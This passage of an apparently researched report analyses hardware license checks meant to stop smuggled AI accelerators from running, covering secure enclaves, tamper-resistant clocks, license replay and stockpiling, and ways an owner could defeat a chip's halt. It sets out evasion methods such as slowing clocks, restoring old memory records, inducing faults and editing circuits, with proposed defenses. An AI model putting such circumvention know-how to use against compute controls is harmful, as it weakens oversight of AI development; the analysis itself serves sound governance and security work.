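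That first version of SGX is the closest precedent for a license check, because Intel designed it to resist the computer's owner. Goodin writes that it went into ordinary PCs to prevent people from building devices that could extract high-definition films. Foreshadow still broke it with software. Intel later dropped SGX from its consumer processors, partly for performance reasons according to Sakurai, and people who bought newer Intel PCs could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on them with approved software. Intel kept only the version designed on the assumption that whoever has the machine can be trusted.

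NVIDIA claims only partial protection against physical attacks. In a white paper, Nertney promises that someone tapping the connections outside the GPU can't read the data, but excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, the excluded attacks include opening the GPU's package and probing the links to its memory. NVIDIA considers this highly impractical and therefore doesn't encrypt that memory while the GPU is working. The company's marketing has been less careful. Goodin quotes a claim that the technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". After TEE.fail, NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk to GPUs from this kind of attack.

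In a license scheme, the owner would supply those physical controls, and the owner is the person the issuer suspects. A guarantee that excludes physical attacks therefore covers hardly any of what the issuer needs. The repairs that researchers have proposed since 2025 have the same limitation. Sakurai's proposal lets an organization sign a certificate for each processor it looks after, so that a customer can confirm that a machine belongs to, for example, a well-known cloud company. An issuer could use this to trust reports from that company's chips, but a certificate that a front company signed for its own chips would be worthless.

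### Hardware that has held up better

The best bank security modules resist every known type of physical attack, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook on security engineering (2020). His team at Cambridge spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a module that IBM designed to resist well-funded organizations, and never found a way through its hardware. When a membrane around the electronics detects cutting or drilling, the module erases its keys.

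The failures were in the software. Anderson and a colleague found that the banking program most customers ran on the 4758 would leak keys or PINs in response to a series of permitted commands. In 2019 other researchers found a programming error in a different maker's module that let them install their own firmware and download all the module's secrets. A license check has fewer commands than a banking program, and it would be wise to keep the number small.

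The 4758's defense is hard to copy on an AI accelerator. The module was small and used little power, so IBM could seal it in plastic. An H100 can draw 700 watts and needs constant cooling. A chipmaker could seal a small security module beside the GPU, but the connection between them would then need protecting. Alarms can also go off without an attack. Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived, and he notes that a device that destroys itself when frozen can't be shipped normally, because aircraft holds can get as cold as minus 40 degrees.

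Erasing keys also protects less in a chip that needs no secret to run. A chip with Petrie's public-key blocks has no license key to erase, so it would need some other way to disable itself if someone cut into it. The symmetric variant could wipe its keys, after which no license would work. The public-key design best resists an attacker who reads the chip's contents, but it gives up this proven way of responding to physical tampering.

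CNAS chose Apple's Secure Enclave as its example, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely held up in recent years. Its separation from the phone's main processor has helped. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the startup code of every iPhone from the 4s to the X. Apple could not patch it, but it did not by itself expose the enclave's keys. However, researchers later found flaws in the startup code of the enclave itself on some older models. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* also notes that attackers have had successes against phone enclaves designed to resist physical attack.

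Besides the difference in stakes that Rohlf raised, the phone has three security advantages that a licensed chip would lack. The owner's passcode, which a thief doesn't have, helps protect the data. The owner wants security updates and installs them. And a thief usually has only one phone, so a failed attempt may destroy the only copy of what they were after, while the owner of 10,000 AI chips can ruin dozens of them to learn how they work.

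A chip's own key may be safer if it is never stored permanently. Fuses hold a key even when the power is off, and *Research Directions* warns that someone with the right microscope may be able to read them. A physical unclonable function is a circuit that regenerates the key from tiny manufacturing differences each time the chip starts, and probing the circuit should change the key it produces. Rohlf thinks that having to extract such a key separately from every chip could make an attack significantly more expensive. Some low-cost commercial devices already use these circuits, but researchers have attacked several types, and the circuits' limits need more study.

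### What carries over to AI accelerators

Shared secrets are as dangerous in AI chips as in other hardware, because the danger doesn't depend on the kind of chip. Once HDCP's master key and Secret Network's were outside the hardware, everything they protected was exposed. A fleet of 10,000 AI chips at $40,000 each would be worth $400 million, about seven times the total market value of Secret Network's currency when Chuang and colleagues wrote. No license scheme should store in one chip a secret that can produce licenses for another.

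The cheap memory attacks of 2025 apply much less directly to the H100. They worked on memory modules that plug into a server's motherboard, whereas the H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU. Nertney writes that when data leaves the GPU, NVIDIA's encryption changes with every message, so identical data is encrypted differently each time. Sakurai notes that Intel's enclaves exposed their signing keys because those keys passed through main memory. The H100's identity key should never leave the GPU. To extract it, an attacker would have to open the package or find a flaw in the GPU's security processors, and there is no published price for either.

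It was reasonable to assume that such an attack was impractical for a cloud company's staff, who would have to carry it out unnoticed on a customer's machine. The assumption is much weaker for an owner with a laboratory, spare chips and no inspectors. Within five years, the $170,000 estimate proved at least 170 times too high, mostly because nobody had tried to do the work cheaply.

Software attacks like TPM-FAIL and Foreshadow are more worrying for a large fleet. An AI accelerator also signs reports on request with a private key, and if the signing process leaked that key, an owner could use a program to collect keys from thousands of chips. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely such a leak is. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations identify different GPU processors as the one that produces the report. Before relying on these reports, an issuer would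 need independent testers with access to the design to test it against an attacker who owns the chip.

With Petrie's public-key check, stealing a chip's own key would not make the chip run without a license. But the issuer would lose reliable information, which matters most for the chips it already has reason to worry about. Reports from a cloud company's guarded data center could still be good evidence. For chips in a suspected smuggler's building, the issuer would need to see the hardware.

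## Measuring time and use when the owner controls the hardware

An owner may be able to extend a genuine license without forging one or stealing a key. A one-week license works like a permanent one if the chip never detects that the week is over, or if the owner can reload the same license every week. To do this, the owner has to falsify the chip's record of elapsed time, completed work or used licenses, and the owner controls the chip's power, its network connection and much of the storage around it.

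### Three ways to make a license run out

The issuer can put an end date in the license. The chip compares that date with a clock and stops once the date has passed. Only this method lets a regulator know the day every license will end, whether or not the owner uses the chip. But the chip must have the correct date even after six months without power in a warehouse, so it needs a clock with its own battery or a reliable message from outside. If the owner can slow the clock or set it back, the license lasts past its end date. If the clock jumps ahead or its battery fails, a chip with a valid license may stop.

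Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles instead of relying on a date. The chip needs an accurate counter and a permanent record of the licenses it has already started. The method fails if the counter misses some of the chip's work or if the owner can erase the record.

For each new approval, the chip generates a nonce and the issuer signs it. In the 2025 design with many security blocks, each block's allowance is zero when the power comes on, so a power cut can only reduce the owner's licensed time. The block needs a random number generator that does not repeat itself, and the owner cannot get a new license unless the issuer responds. The nonce shows that a license is new but not when it should end, so the block still needs a meter to count down the allowance.

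| | End date | Count of cycles or operations | Fresh approval for a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip relies on | A clock that always has the right date | A counter that misses nothing and a permanent record of used licenses | Nonces that never repeat, and a meter |
| After a power cut | The license keeps running out if the clock has a battery; if not, the chip loses the date | The license stops running out, though the owner may lose the unused part | The allowance returns to zero |
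| How a dishonest owner gains | The clock runs slow or goes back | The counter misses work, or an old record returns | A nonce repeats, or the meter misses work |
| How a lawful owner loses | The clock jumps ahead or its battery dies | Frequent restarts waste licenses | The issuer does not answer after a restart |

An issuer can give a license both an end date and a cycle limit, so that it ends when it reaches either one. An owner who slowed the calendar clock would still reach the cycle limit. But a fault in either the clock or the cycle counter could stop a chip that is being used lawfully.

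### What an owner gains from a slow clock

Slowing a chip's calendar clock does not slow its computing. If a license ends after seven days and the owner makes the calendar clock run at half speed, the clock takes 14 real days to reach the end date. The chip works at full speed throughout, so the owner gets twice the computing that the issuer approved.

Slowing the clock whose cycles the chip counts makes the license last longer but gives the owner almost no extra computing, because that clock also drives the arithmetic. At half speed, Petrie's sample license lasts about two weeks instead of one, but the chip does roughly the same amount of work.

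This holds only if the chip counts cycles of the clock that drives its arithmetic circuits. AI chips probably have several clocks, and if the meter followed a different one, the owner could slow that clock while the work carried on. Petrie suggests comparing the clocks, since a mismatch could reveal tampering. Work is also not exactly proportional to cycles. When the arithmetic clock halves, a job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory loses less than half its speed, so the owner gets more work per counted cycle. A second meter on memory traffic would limit that gain.

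A cycle count limits how much computing the owner can do but not when, so it can't ensure that chips stop by a certain day. Once the issuer stops signing licenses, a chip run at half speed can keep going for twice as long as one at full speed, though it produces less each day.

### Choosing what to count

Cycles are one of several possible measures. O'Gara and colleagues list others from RAND's 2024 paper, including elapsed time, time switched on, energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moved to and from memory. Modern GPUs already have counters for many of these to help programmers diagnose slow software. Users can reset those counters, but a license meter would need counters that only a valid new license could reset.

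A license that counts only certain kinds of work can miss some AI use. GPUs have separate circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions precisely, and integer arithmetic, which is less precise but fast. AI models can use either. If a license counted only floating-point operations, a customer could run integer versions of a model without using up any of the license. Counting clock cycles avoids this problem because every kind of work takes cycles, but an idle chip with its clock running uses up its license as fast as a busy one.

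A rough measure is good enough for export controls, which decide whether a customer may use a chip at all. An agreement that limited the size of training runs would need a measure closer to the actual work, such as arithmetic operations combined with the traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that tracking several quantities would also make tampering harder to hide, because the owner would have to keep all the readings consistent.

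The chip also has to compare its meter with its allowance often enough. Petrie proposes tying the comparison to operations that the chip performs constantly and that an owner would struggle to disable. Even a perfect meter can't enforce the license if the owner can physically interfere with the circuit that halts the chip.

### Protected clocks in rented films and music

Companies that rented out films and music had to deal with customers who set their computers' clocks back. Microsoft's Windows Media system let a seller specify that a license should stop working, or be deleted, if the clock went backwards. The software only had to store the latest clock reading and compare new readings with it. This check detects a clock that jumps back, but not one that runs slow.

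Microsoft's later system, PlayReady, distinguishes between an anti-rollback clock, which detects backward jumps, and a secure clock, which a trusted server sets. A mobile phone industry standard, OMA DRM 2.0, also called for a separate clock that the user could not change. Both approaches suit a device whose owner wants to keep using the service, because the device has to contact a server anyway to get more films. The owner of smuggled AI chips, however, may never let them contact a server.

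Protected clocks can also fail honest customers. On March 1, 2010, the internal clocks of older PlayStation 3 consoles treated 2010 as a leap year and reset themselves. Sony said that owners had trouble signing in and starting some games, and that some could not play rented films even though the rentals had not expired. The consoles recovered about a day later, when their clocks moved past the nonexistent date. A similar bug in a licensed AI chip could cause same-day outages at every data center that used it.

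### What a TPM's clock measures

Trusted platform modules (TPMs) have clocks for purposes similar to licensing. According to *SvTPM* (2019), which describes a software version of the module for cloud computers, a TPM has to time how long it refuses service after too many wrong passwords and enforce permissions with time limits, such as a key that works for one day.

A TPM's clock advances only while the module has power, so it can fall behind the calendar. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the manual for a common TPM program, the module reports how many milliseconds it has had power since it last started, and how many in total since someone last cleared it. A seven-day permission timed by this clock would last 21 calendar days on a computer that is on for eight hours a day. The engineer Kiszka (2025) notes that a TPM has no battery-backed clock, and expects it to save the last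 time it recorded so that its time does not jump backwards after a power cut.

*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) reports that a TPM's owner can also set its clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a seven-day license would last 10.4 days and a one-year license almost 18 months. The limit keeps the damage modest, but an issuer that relied on this clock would have to assume that every dishonest owner would get about 48 percent more time than it had approved.

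The issuer could detect some of this from the TPM's signed reports. According to the TPM specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), each report includes the clock reading and counts of how many times the module has reset and restarted. The issuer can supply a nonce for the report, so an old report won't pass as a new one. If two reports a week apart showed that the clock had advanced only 4.7 days and the module had not restarted between them, the issuer would know the clock was running slow. If the module had restarted, the owner could say the machine had been off, and the issuer could not check this from the reports.

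### Intel's withdrawn time service

Intel once provided SGX enclaves with trusted time and monotonic counters through a helper called the Platform Services Enclave. Server hardware lacks this helper, according to Intel, and the company withdrew the service from all Linux computers in version 2.9 of its software kit. Bettinger and colleagues date the withdrawal of the time function to 2020.

Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support page last reviewed in 2021, confirms that enclaves on Linux servers had no way to get trusted time from SGX. It reports that some cloud companies use a remote time source and some use a TPM for counters. Intel suggests having an ordinary program outside the enclave fetch the time. This works if the person running that program is honest, but in a license scheme that person is the chip's owner,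 who could withhold the time.

Even while Intel supported the counters, they were poorly suited to frequent updates. In 2017, researchers led from ETH Zurich found that each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and that the memory behind the counters would wear out after about a million writes, or a few days of constant use. A license that needs one increase a week would never approach that limit, but a meter that saved every change would.

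Newer enclaves that protect whole virtual machines do better. Bettinger and colleagues report that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine's timekeeping even from the cloud operator's software. Under TDX, if that software shifts the clock while the virtual machine is paused, resuming the machine produces an error. TDX and SEV-SNP were both designed to resist malicious software, and cheap attacks on server memory in 2025 showed that they protect much less against someone with physical access to the hardware.

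### Getting the time from the network

A chip without a reliable clock could get the time over a network. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) surveys weaknesses in every part of a computer's timekeeping, from the quartz crystal that sets its pace to the servers that correct it. Most computers use the Network Time Protocol, and a few malicious servers in its public pool could disrupt clocks across a continent. GPS signals also carry the time, but attackers can easily fake them. Anyone who controls the system software can change the clock, and someone with physical access can alter the crystal's frequency without leaving a digital trace.

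Nasrullah and Anwar also point out that time messages are unusually sensitive to delay. A genuine signed message giving the time as noon sets the clock three hours slow if it arrives at three o'clock. Encryption doesn't prevent this, and a chip's owner can delay the message because they control the wire that carries it.

A chip can limit the error by sending a nonce with its request, counting its own cycles while it waits, and rejecting any reply that takes more than a minute. The time in an accepted reply is then at most about a minute old. But a chip that can get a signed reply this quickly could just as easily get a fresh license. Delaying the license doesn't help the owner, because the chip has no allowance left while it waits. An issuer with a quick connection to the chip therefore gains little from also sending it the time.

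Several enclaves could instead keep time together, so that they rarely need an outside source. Bettinger and colleagues built a public version of Triad, a protocol that does this, and attacked it. An attacker who controlled one machine's operating system could change the speed of that machine's clock. The attacker could also make honest machines jump to times arbitrarily far in the future, and those machines then passed the error on to others. This happened because the enclaves never move their clocks back, so the group follows whichever clock is furthest ahead. If a data center used such a group to check whether its licenses had expired, one compromised machine could make licenses expire early throughout the building.

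Bettinger and colleagues also describe an earlier design, T3E, which takes its time from a TPM and lets a program use each reading only a limited number of times. If someone holds back new readings, the program stalls. They object that the right limit is hard to choose for an ordinary program, which might stall when nobody is attacking it. A license check could use a very loose limit, such as one new reading an hour, and should stall when readings stop arriving. But the TPM's owner could still slow its clock.

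All of these schemes are precise enough for a license. Even without an attack, the Triad clocks drifted by about 110 parts per million, much more than the 15 that the Network Time Protocol allows, but that adds up to less than five hours over five years. An ordinary clock inside the chip would be accurate enough if it always had power and nobody interfered with it.

### Timekeeping that treats the owner as a suspect

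The newest published work, *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026), starts from a situation much like licensing. Carmakers sell some features by subscription and may bill for others by the hour, so a driver has a reason to make the car underreport its use. The paper introduces Keyfort, a set of additions to enclaves on processors that use the open RISC-V design.

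Keyfort measures how long an enclave has been running. The firmware that supervises the enclaves reads a hardware timer each time the processor enters or leaves an enclave, and adds the time between the two readings to a total. Other firmware with the same high privileges could normally change the timer, so the supervising firmware blocks access to it when the machine starts. The timekeeping code is only about 50 lines long, which makes it easy to audit.

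Keyfort's timer counts ticks since the last restart and does not give a calendar date. The supervising firmware keeps the running total in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A program that charged by the hour would have to save the total itself and prevent the owner from substituting an older copy. Keyfort provides counters for that purpose.

Wilde and colleagues consider an attacker who physically has the device, including its owner, but they assume that neither the hardware nor the supervising firmware can be compromised. An owner who interfered with the signal driving the timer would violate that assumption. Keyfort therefore shows how to keep an accurate count despite malicious software, but the count's reliability still depends on the hardware.

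An AI chip could have its own protected calendar clock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a clock that corrects itself for temperature and pressure. It might also delete the chip's license keys if its sensors report something abnormal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on devices that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips, would place the clock behind the same tamper sensors as the rest of the device. Both call for a power source that keeps working during shipping and storage.

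The memo also suggests a fail-safe that destroys the device if all power runs out. This would stop an owner from removing the battery to get past the sensors, but it would also destroy a lawful owner's chip if the battery died on a warehouse shelf. A gentler version would instead refuse old licenses after a loss of power and require a new approval from the issuer. Losing the battery would then be inconvenient but would not reduce security.

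### Using one license twice

In Petrie's 2024 design, the license number guards against replay, and the chip ID guards against copying a license to another chip. The ID must be permanent. For chips with secure storage but no ID, Petrie suggests generating a random ID and storing it there.

Copying can also be a problem inside one machine if software does the metering. Wilde and colleagues describe cloning, in which someone runs two copies of the same enclave and each keeps its own record. Two copies of a license check might each start the same license and count it down independently. Keyfort lets only one copy of an enclave run at a time unless its developer has allowed more. A meter made of circuits doesn't have this weakness, since software cannot duplicate it.

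An owner could also attack the record of used licenses. Suppose a chip writes in ordinary flash memory that it has used license 12. An owner who could replace that record with an older copy, made when the last license used was number 11, could use license 12 again. Petrie points out that signing the record would prevent simple changes but not this replacement, because the older copy has a genuine signature.

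The same weakness undermined the iPhone 5c's limit on wrong passcodes. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, showed that restoring an earlier copy of the phone's memory also restored its passcode attempts. He had to take the phone apart, but the parts he needed were cheap and came from ordinary electronics suppliers. Months earlier, the FBI director had said this approach did not work on that model. Apple moved the limit into dedicated security hardware in later iPhones, and even newer models keep the count in a separate tamper-resistant storage chip.

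A monotonic counter can keep a program from accepting an old copy of its records, if the owner cannot turn the counter back. In Keyfort, a program can raise its counter each time it saves its records and put the new number in the saved copy. If the counter reads 12 and the copy is labeled 11, the program rejects the copy. TPMs protect their saved sessions in a related way. The TPM specification allows software to reload a saved session only once. The integrity check also includes a value that changes whenever the module resets, so a session saved before a reset no longer loads.

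### Keeping a count through a power cut

A counter needs storage that survives a power cut, but the common kinds wear out with repeated writes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the running count in fast memory and adding a capacitor, which stores enough electricity for the chip to copy the count to flash when the power fails. The chip could also save the count every hour in case someone interrupts that last copy.

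Saving every hour would take about 44,000 writes over five years, while a typical flash cell lasts for around 100,000. Saving every minute would take 2.6 million, so the chip would have to spread the writes over many cells.

O'Gara and colleagues also suggest rounding the count up each time the chip starts. If the chip saves the count hourly and has no working capacitor, a sudden power cut could leave up to an hour of use unrecorded. Adding an hour at every start would prevent an owner from gaining by cutting the power, and a lawful owner would lose at most an hour per start. In Petrie's 2024 design, by contrast, an owner who restarts the chip on the first day of a week-long license loses nearly the whole week. Rounding up depends on flash memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and O'Gara and colleagues would put that memory inside a secure enclosure with a filtered power supply.

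Fuses avoid this difficulty, but counting to 1,000 takes 1,000 fuses, compared with ten bits of ordinary memory. Because each license uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses needs licenses of at least 18.3 days to last five years. Daily licenses would need 1,826 fuses over the same period, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000.

Restarts use up fuses faster. Suppose licenses last 18.3 days and the owner restarts the machine every 30 days. Each month the owner would use one full license and part of a second, which the restart would cancel. The 100 fuses would run out in just over four years instead of five.

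A chip could do some of the counting in ordinary memory instead of fuses. It would burn one fuse at each restart, accept only licenses that name the current restart number, and use ordinary memory to keep track of the license numbers used since that restart. A power cut would erase the ordinary memory, but it would also raise the restart number and so cancel all earlier licenses. A chip that restarted monthly would need about 61 fuses in five years, however short its licenses were. However, each restart would use up one of the chip's limited supply of fuses, so an intruder who could repeatedly restart a company's servers could permanently disable its chips.

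In the 2025 design, some security blocks have their own fuse counters, made from antifuses, which start out disconnected and become permanently connected when the chip writes to them. Writing needs a higher voltage than normal operation, and the circuit that supplies it probably serves several blocks. Petrie warns that an attacker might disable that supply, which would stop the counters from advancing. A block should therefore confirm that the antifuse has changed before it adds the new allowance.

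### The chance that a nonce repeats

Blocks that use random nonces don't need fuses for counting, but an old license would work again if its nonce came up a second time. Petrie estimates the chance of this at about 1 in 10^25 for a 128-bit nonce, assuming 36 trillion earlier licenses.

Petrie reached that total by multiplying a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip, two licenses per block per day and five years of use, but the product is 3.65 trillion, so the chance is ten times smaller, about 1 in 10^26. Even the chance that any two nonces in the fleet match during those five years is only about 2 in 100 trillion.

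These figures depend on good random numbers. If a design flaw left only 32 bits of real randomness, a block could produce at most 4.3 billion different nonces. One chip's 1,000 blocks would collect 3.65 million licenses in five years, and each new nonce would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching the nonce in one of them.

Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness in each block. Including the block's ID in the signed message would also help, since a license could then match only nonces from the same block. With the same flaw, the chance of a match would fall to about 1 in 1.2 million. That would still be poor protection, but independent testers should easily find a flaw that severe before the chip goes on sale.

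### Saved-up licenses

An owner can also stockpile valid licenses instead of reusing old ones. If a chip has just started a one-week license and has four more in reserve, it can keep running for up to five weeks after the issuer stops signing.

With a stockpile of that size, ten thousand chips could run for five weeks, providing 8.4 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million for the final training run of its V3 model, on chips with somewhat slower interconnects. If an issuer stopped signing licenses because a developer had found a dangerous capability, the developer might still finish several more training runs.

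Because cycle-counted licenses never expire, the owner could store them for years and use them after a dispute began. The owner cannot pool them on fewer chips, since each works on only one chip.

The length of the licenses and the number in reserve determine how long the issuer has to wait. The table assumes that an owner has one license in use and four unused, and that the chip runs all the time at its normal speed.

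| License length | Fuses needed over five years | Longest run after issuing stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,826 | 5 days |
| 1 week | 261 | 5 weeks |
| 18.3 days | 100 | 13 weeks |
| 30 days | 61 | 21 weeks |

The issuer therefore can't respond to an emergency as quickly when a chip has few spare fuses. If a chip has only 100, the issuer could allow one unused license instead of four, but the chip might still run for more than five weeks.

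Petrie's remedy is to check through attestation that owners use their licenses. This keeps the reserve of unused licenses within what the issuer allows, unless the owner has extracted the chip's private key. The issuer could also limit the reserve without relying on reports, by signing at most one week's worth of licenses per chip each week. An owner could then save up licenses only by leaving chips idle.

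O'Gara and colleagues propose a real-time clock so that a license can carry a last start date. For example, a license signed in January might have to be started by the end of February. This is probably the best use for a real-time clock, because an owner who slowed it could start stored licenses late, but the other defenses would still prevent them from using any license twice.

Fresh approvals prevent most stockpiling, since the owner can't get a license for a nonce the chip hasn't generated yet. Some risk remains in the 2025 design because each valid license adds to a block's allowance. If the issuer signed every request immediately, an owner could keep submitting new nonces and build up months of allowance inside a running chip. The issuer should therefore sign only one license per block in each period, or the chipmaker should cap the allowance a block can hold. The cap is safer because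 it would still work if someone tricked the issuer's servers into signing too often.

Removing the reserve entirely would expose lawful owners to outages whenever the issuer is slow to answer. Petrie would let the issuer choose the number of licenses per chip, so the number could vary with the risk. A cloud company that admits inspectors might reasonably hold a month's supply, while a new customer in a country with a history of smuggling might get a few days' worth at a time.

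## Making the chip stop when its license runs out

A chip can check its license correctly and still keep running after the license runs out. Even if the signature, the nonce and the meter all work, some circuit has to halt the chip when the allowance reaches zero. An owner who can prevent the halt doesn't need to forge a license, extract a key or slow a clock.

If one circuit controls whether the whole chip halts, it is a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats it can keep using the whole chip after the license expires, however strong the cryptography is. Petrie's 2024 design relies on firmware and on security hardware that chips already have. In 2025, Petrie wrote that such mechanisms could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure.

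The Clipper chip failed at a similar point. The US government promoted it in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that someone with a device could keep the encryption but block officials' access. The encryption was sound, but the check that enforced access relied on a 16-bit code, short enough for a computer to get past in under an hour. The government gave up on the chip within a few years, and NVIDIA now cites it as a warning against backdoors.

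### What the chip does at zero

When its license runs out, a chip could slow down or lose one function instead of stopping completely. According to Ansari, RAND's 2024 version of the idea would cut a GPU to 1 percent of its performance when its license expired. Ten thousand expired chips would do the work of about 100 licensed ones, and each would probably still be fast enough to load a new license. A chip could also restrict a single function, such as its memory traffic. O'Gara and colleagues want more research into how owners might get around such limits on current chips.

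Petrie's blocks work as a "deadman's switch", like the handle a train driver must hold for the train to move. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet, so the chip has to stop unless it receives approval. The Princeton thesis *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) instead describes a hardware module that disables or slows a GPU when an outside monitor sends an authenticated trigger. This suits an operator who wants to shut down a misbehaving AI system, but a smuggler could block the trigger.

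### Ways around the halt

The design papers describe four broad ways to get around a halt.

| Way around the halt | What the owner changes | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with the meter | The count, so that it never reaches zero | Several counters that must agree |
| Avoiding the check | The software, so that it uses only circuits that no check controls | An audit of the chip's layout to confirm that several checks control every path |
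| Inducing a fault | The chip's power or surroundings, so that a check gives the wrong answer | Many separate checks at random moments, and sensors that reset the allowance |
| Editing the circuits | The chip itself, with a focused beam of ions | Checks placed right beside circuits that the chip needs |

Avoiding the check would be the most dangerous attack for a large fleet because it requires only software, so one success would work on every chip of the same model. Editing circuits would be the least dangerous because the attacker has to repeat delicate work on each chip. Induced faults fall in between. Petrie and Aarne describe them as the most common physical attack on secure boot, where they can make a chip without the right protections accept firmware that it should reject.

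### Thousands of separate checks

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip. Each block keeps its own allowance, which rises when the block accepts a license and falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small job that the rest of the chip depends on. The job might be adding numbers or sending data left when its address starts with 0 and right when it starts with 1.

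Attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because an attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and each edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a circuit the chip needs, about 37 percent of chips would survive all 1,000 edits. If the chance were 1 in 100, only about one chip in 23,000 would survive. At ten minutes per edit, one chip would take almost a week of machine time, and 10,000 chips would keep 50 machines busy for nearly four years.

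These figures assume that the attacker must defeat every block. Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie writes that an attacker would have to disable "the majority" of them. The true number depends on how much damage a chip can tolerate, which Petrie does not estimate. AI chips can tolerate some damage. NVIDIA sells the H100 with 132 of the design's 144 processing cores switched on, partly so that it can use chips with a few faulty cores. A chip that lost a tenth of its cores to tampering might still be useful.

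The blocks would take up little space. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block too few. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that a small circuit needs much more space if it is to be protected against faults and against attackers who measure its power use. The objection is sound, but it affects how many blocks a chip can include more than whether the design is feasible. If each block were ten times larger, 1,000 blocks would still take up only 0.5 percent of the chip, and 10,000 would take up 5 percent.

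Ansari's other criticism is that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no hardened boundary around them. Petrie answers that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit circuits with features smaller than 7 nanometers. Well-equipped laboratories have finer tools, however, so Petrie would put some blocks in places that are hard to reach, such as the layers of logic inside a stack of memory chips. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block in case one has a design flaw.

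The design also relies on the factory to make the blocks as drawn, and nobody could patch an altered block after the chips went into use. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1 percent of them, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, and would cost $12 million at $40,000 per chip. Inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration among billions of transistors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique good enough to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during design or manufacture.

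### A checking processor in a sealed box

The main alternative puts one well-protected check outside the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which all data and instructions would pass through on their way in and out. The processor's makers would publish its design so that rival governments could check it for backdoors.

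The guarantee processor could enforce many rules besides a license. It could limit the size of a training run, for example, or allow a model to run only on approved devices. It could also stop the chip if the owner had not installed a firmware update in the past three months, or some other agreed period.

An ordinary AI chip works without a guarantee processor, so an owner who could open the box and remove the chip intact could run it without a license. The enclosure therefore has to detect any opening and disable the chip before the owner can bypass the processor. An owner can't bypass Petrie's blocks this way, because they are part of the chip.

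Erasing the device's secrets, as bank security modules do, would stop the chip only if the chip needed one of them to run. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the chip's firmware with a key that the device erases when someone opens the box. But an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to unlock every chip, and a single disloyal employee of the chipmaker could leak it.

The surer method is to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this:

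- Capacitors could store enough charge to send a damaging voltage through the chip. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
- The chip could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, and stop working for good when a tamper alarm set them. The chipmaker would have to build these in from the start.
- A thin layer of reactive material on the chip could burn out its circuits. This is the most experimental option.

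A mechanism that destroys chips would be an obvious target for saboteurs. Petrie and colleagues would keep it completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely.

Passing all the data through one processor could also slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its host computer would take computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's own. They put the figure at about 3 percent for traffic on the fast links between GPUs and 11 percent for traffic with the chip's memory. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption, and putting the memory inside the enclosure would avoid the need to encrypt memory traffic. Ansari notes that nobody has yet measured the overall slowdown.

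| | Thousands of security blocks | Sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | An owner cannot defeat enough blocks without ruining the chip | The enclosure detects every opening and disables the chip in time |
| Main weak point | A flaw that every block shares | One processor and one boundary protect everything |
| New hardware | A new chip design from the chipmaker | A new processor and enclosure, which another company might add to existing chips |
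| When the power is off | Each allowance returns to zero | The sensors need a battery |
| Repairs | Much the same as today | Opening the box looks like an attack |

The two designs could be combined, and Petrie lists secure enclosures as an extra defense for chips with blocks. An owner would then have to open the enclosure without triggering it before attacking the circuits inside.

### How much tampering the box has to stop

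Engineers usually layer several kinds of protection against tampering. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-resistant if attacking it takes more resources than some attackers have, though others may have enough. A tamper-evident device shows an inspector that someone has attacked it. A tamper-respondent device reacts to the attack, for instance by deleting its keys.

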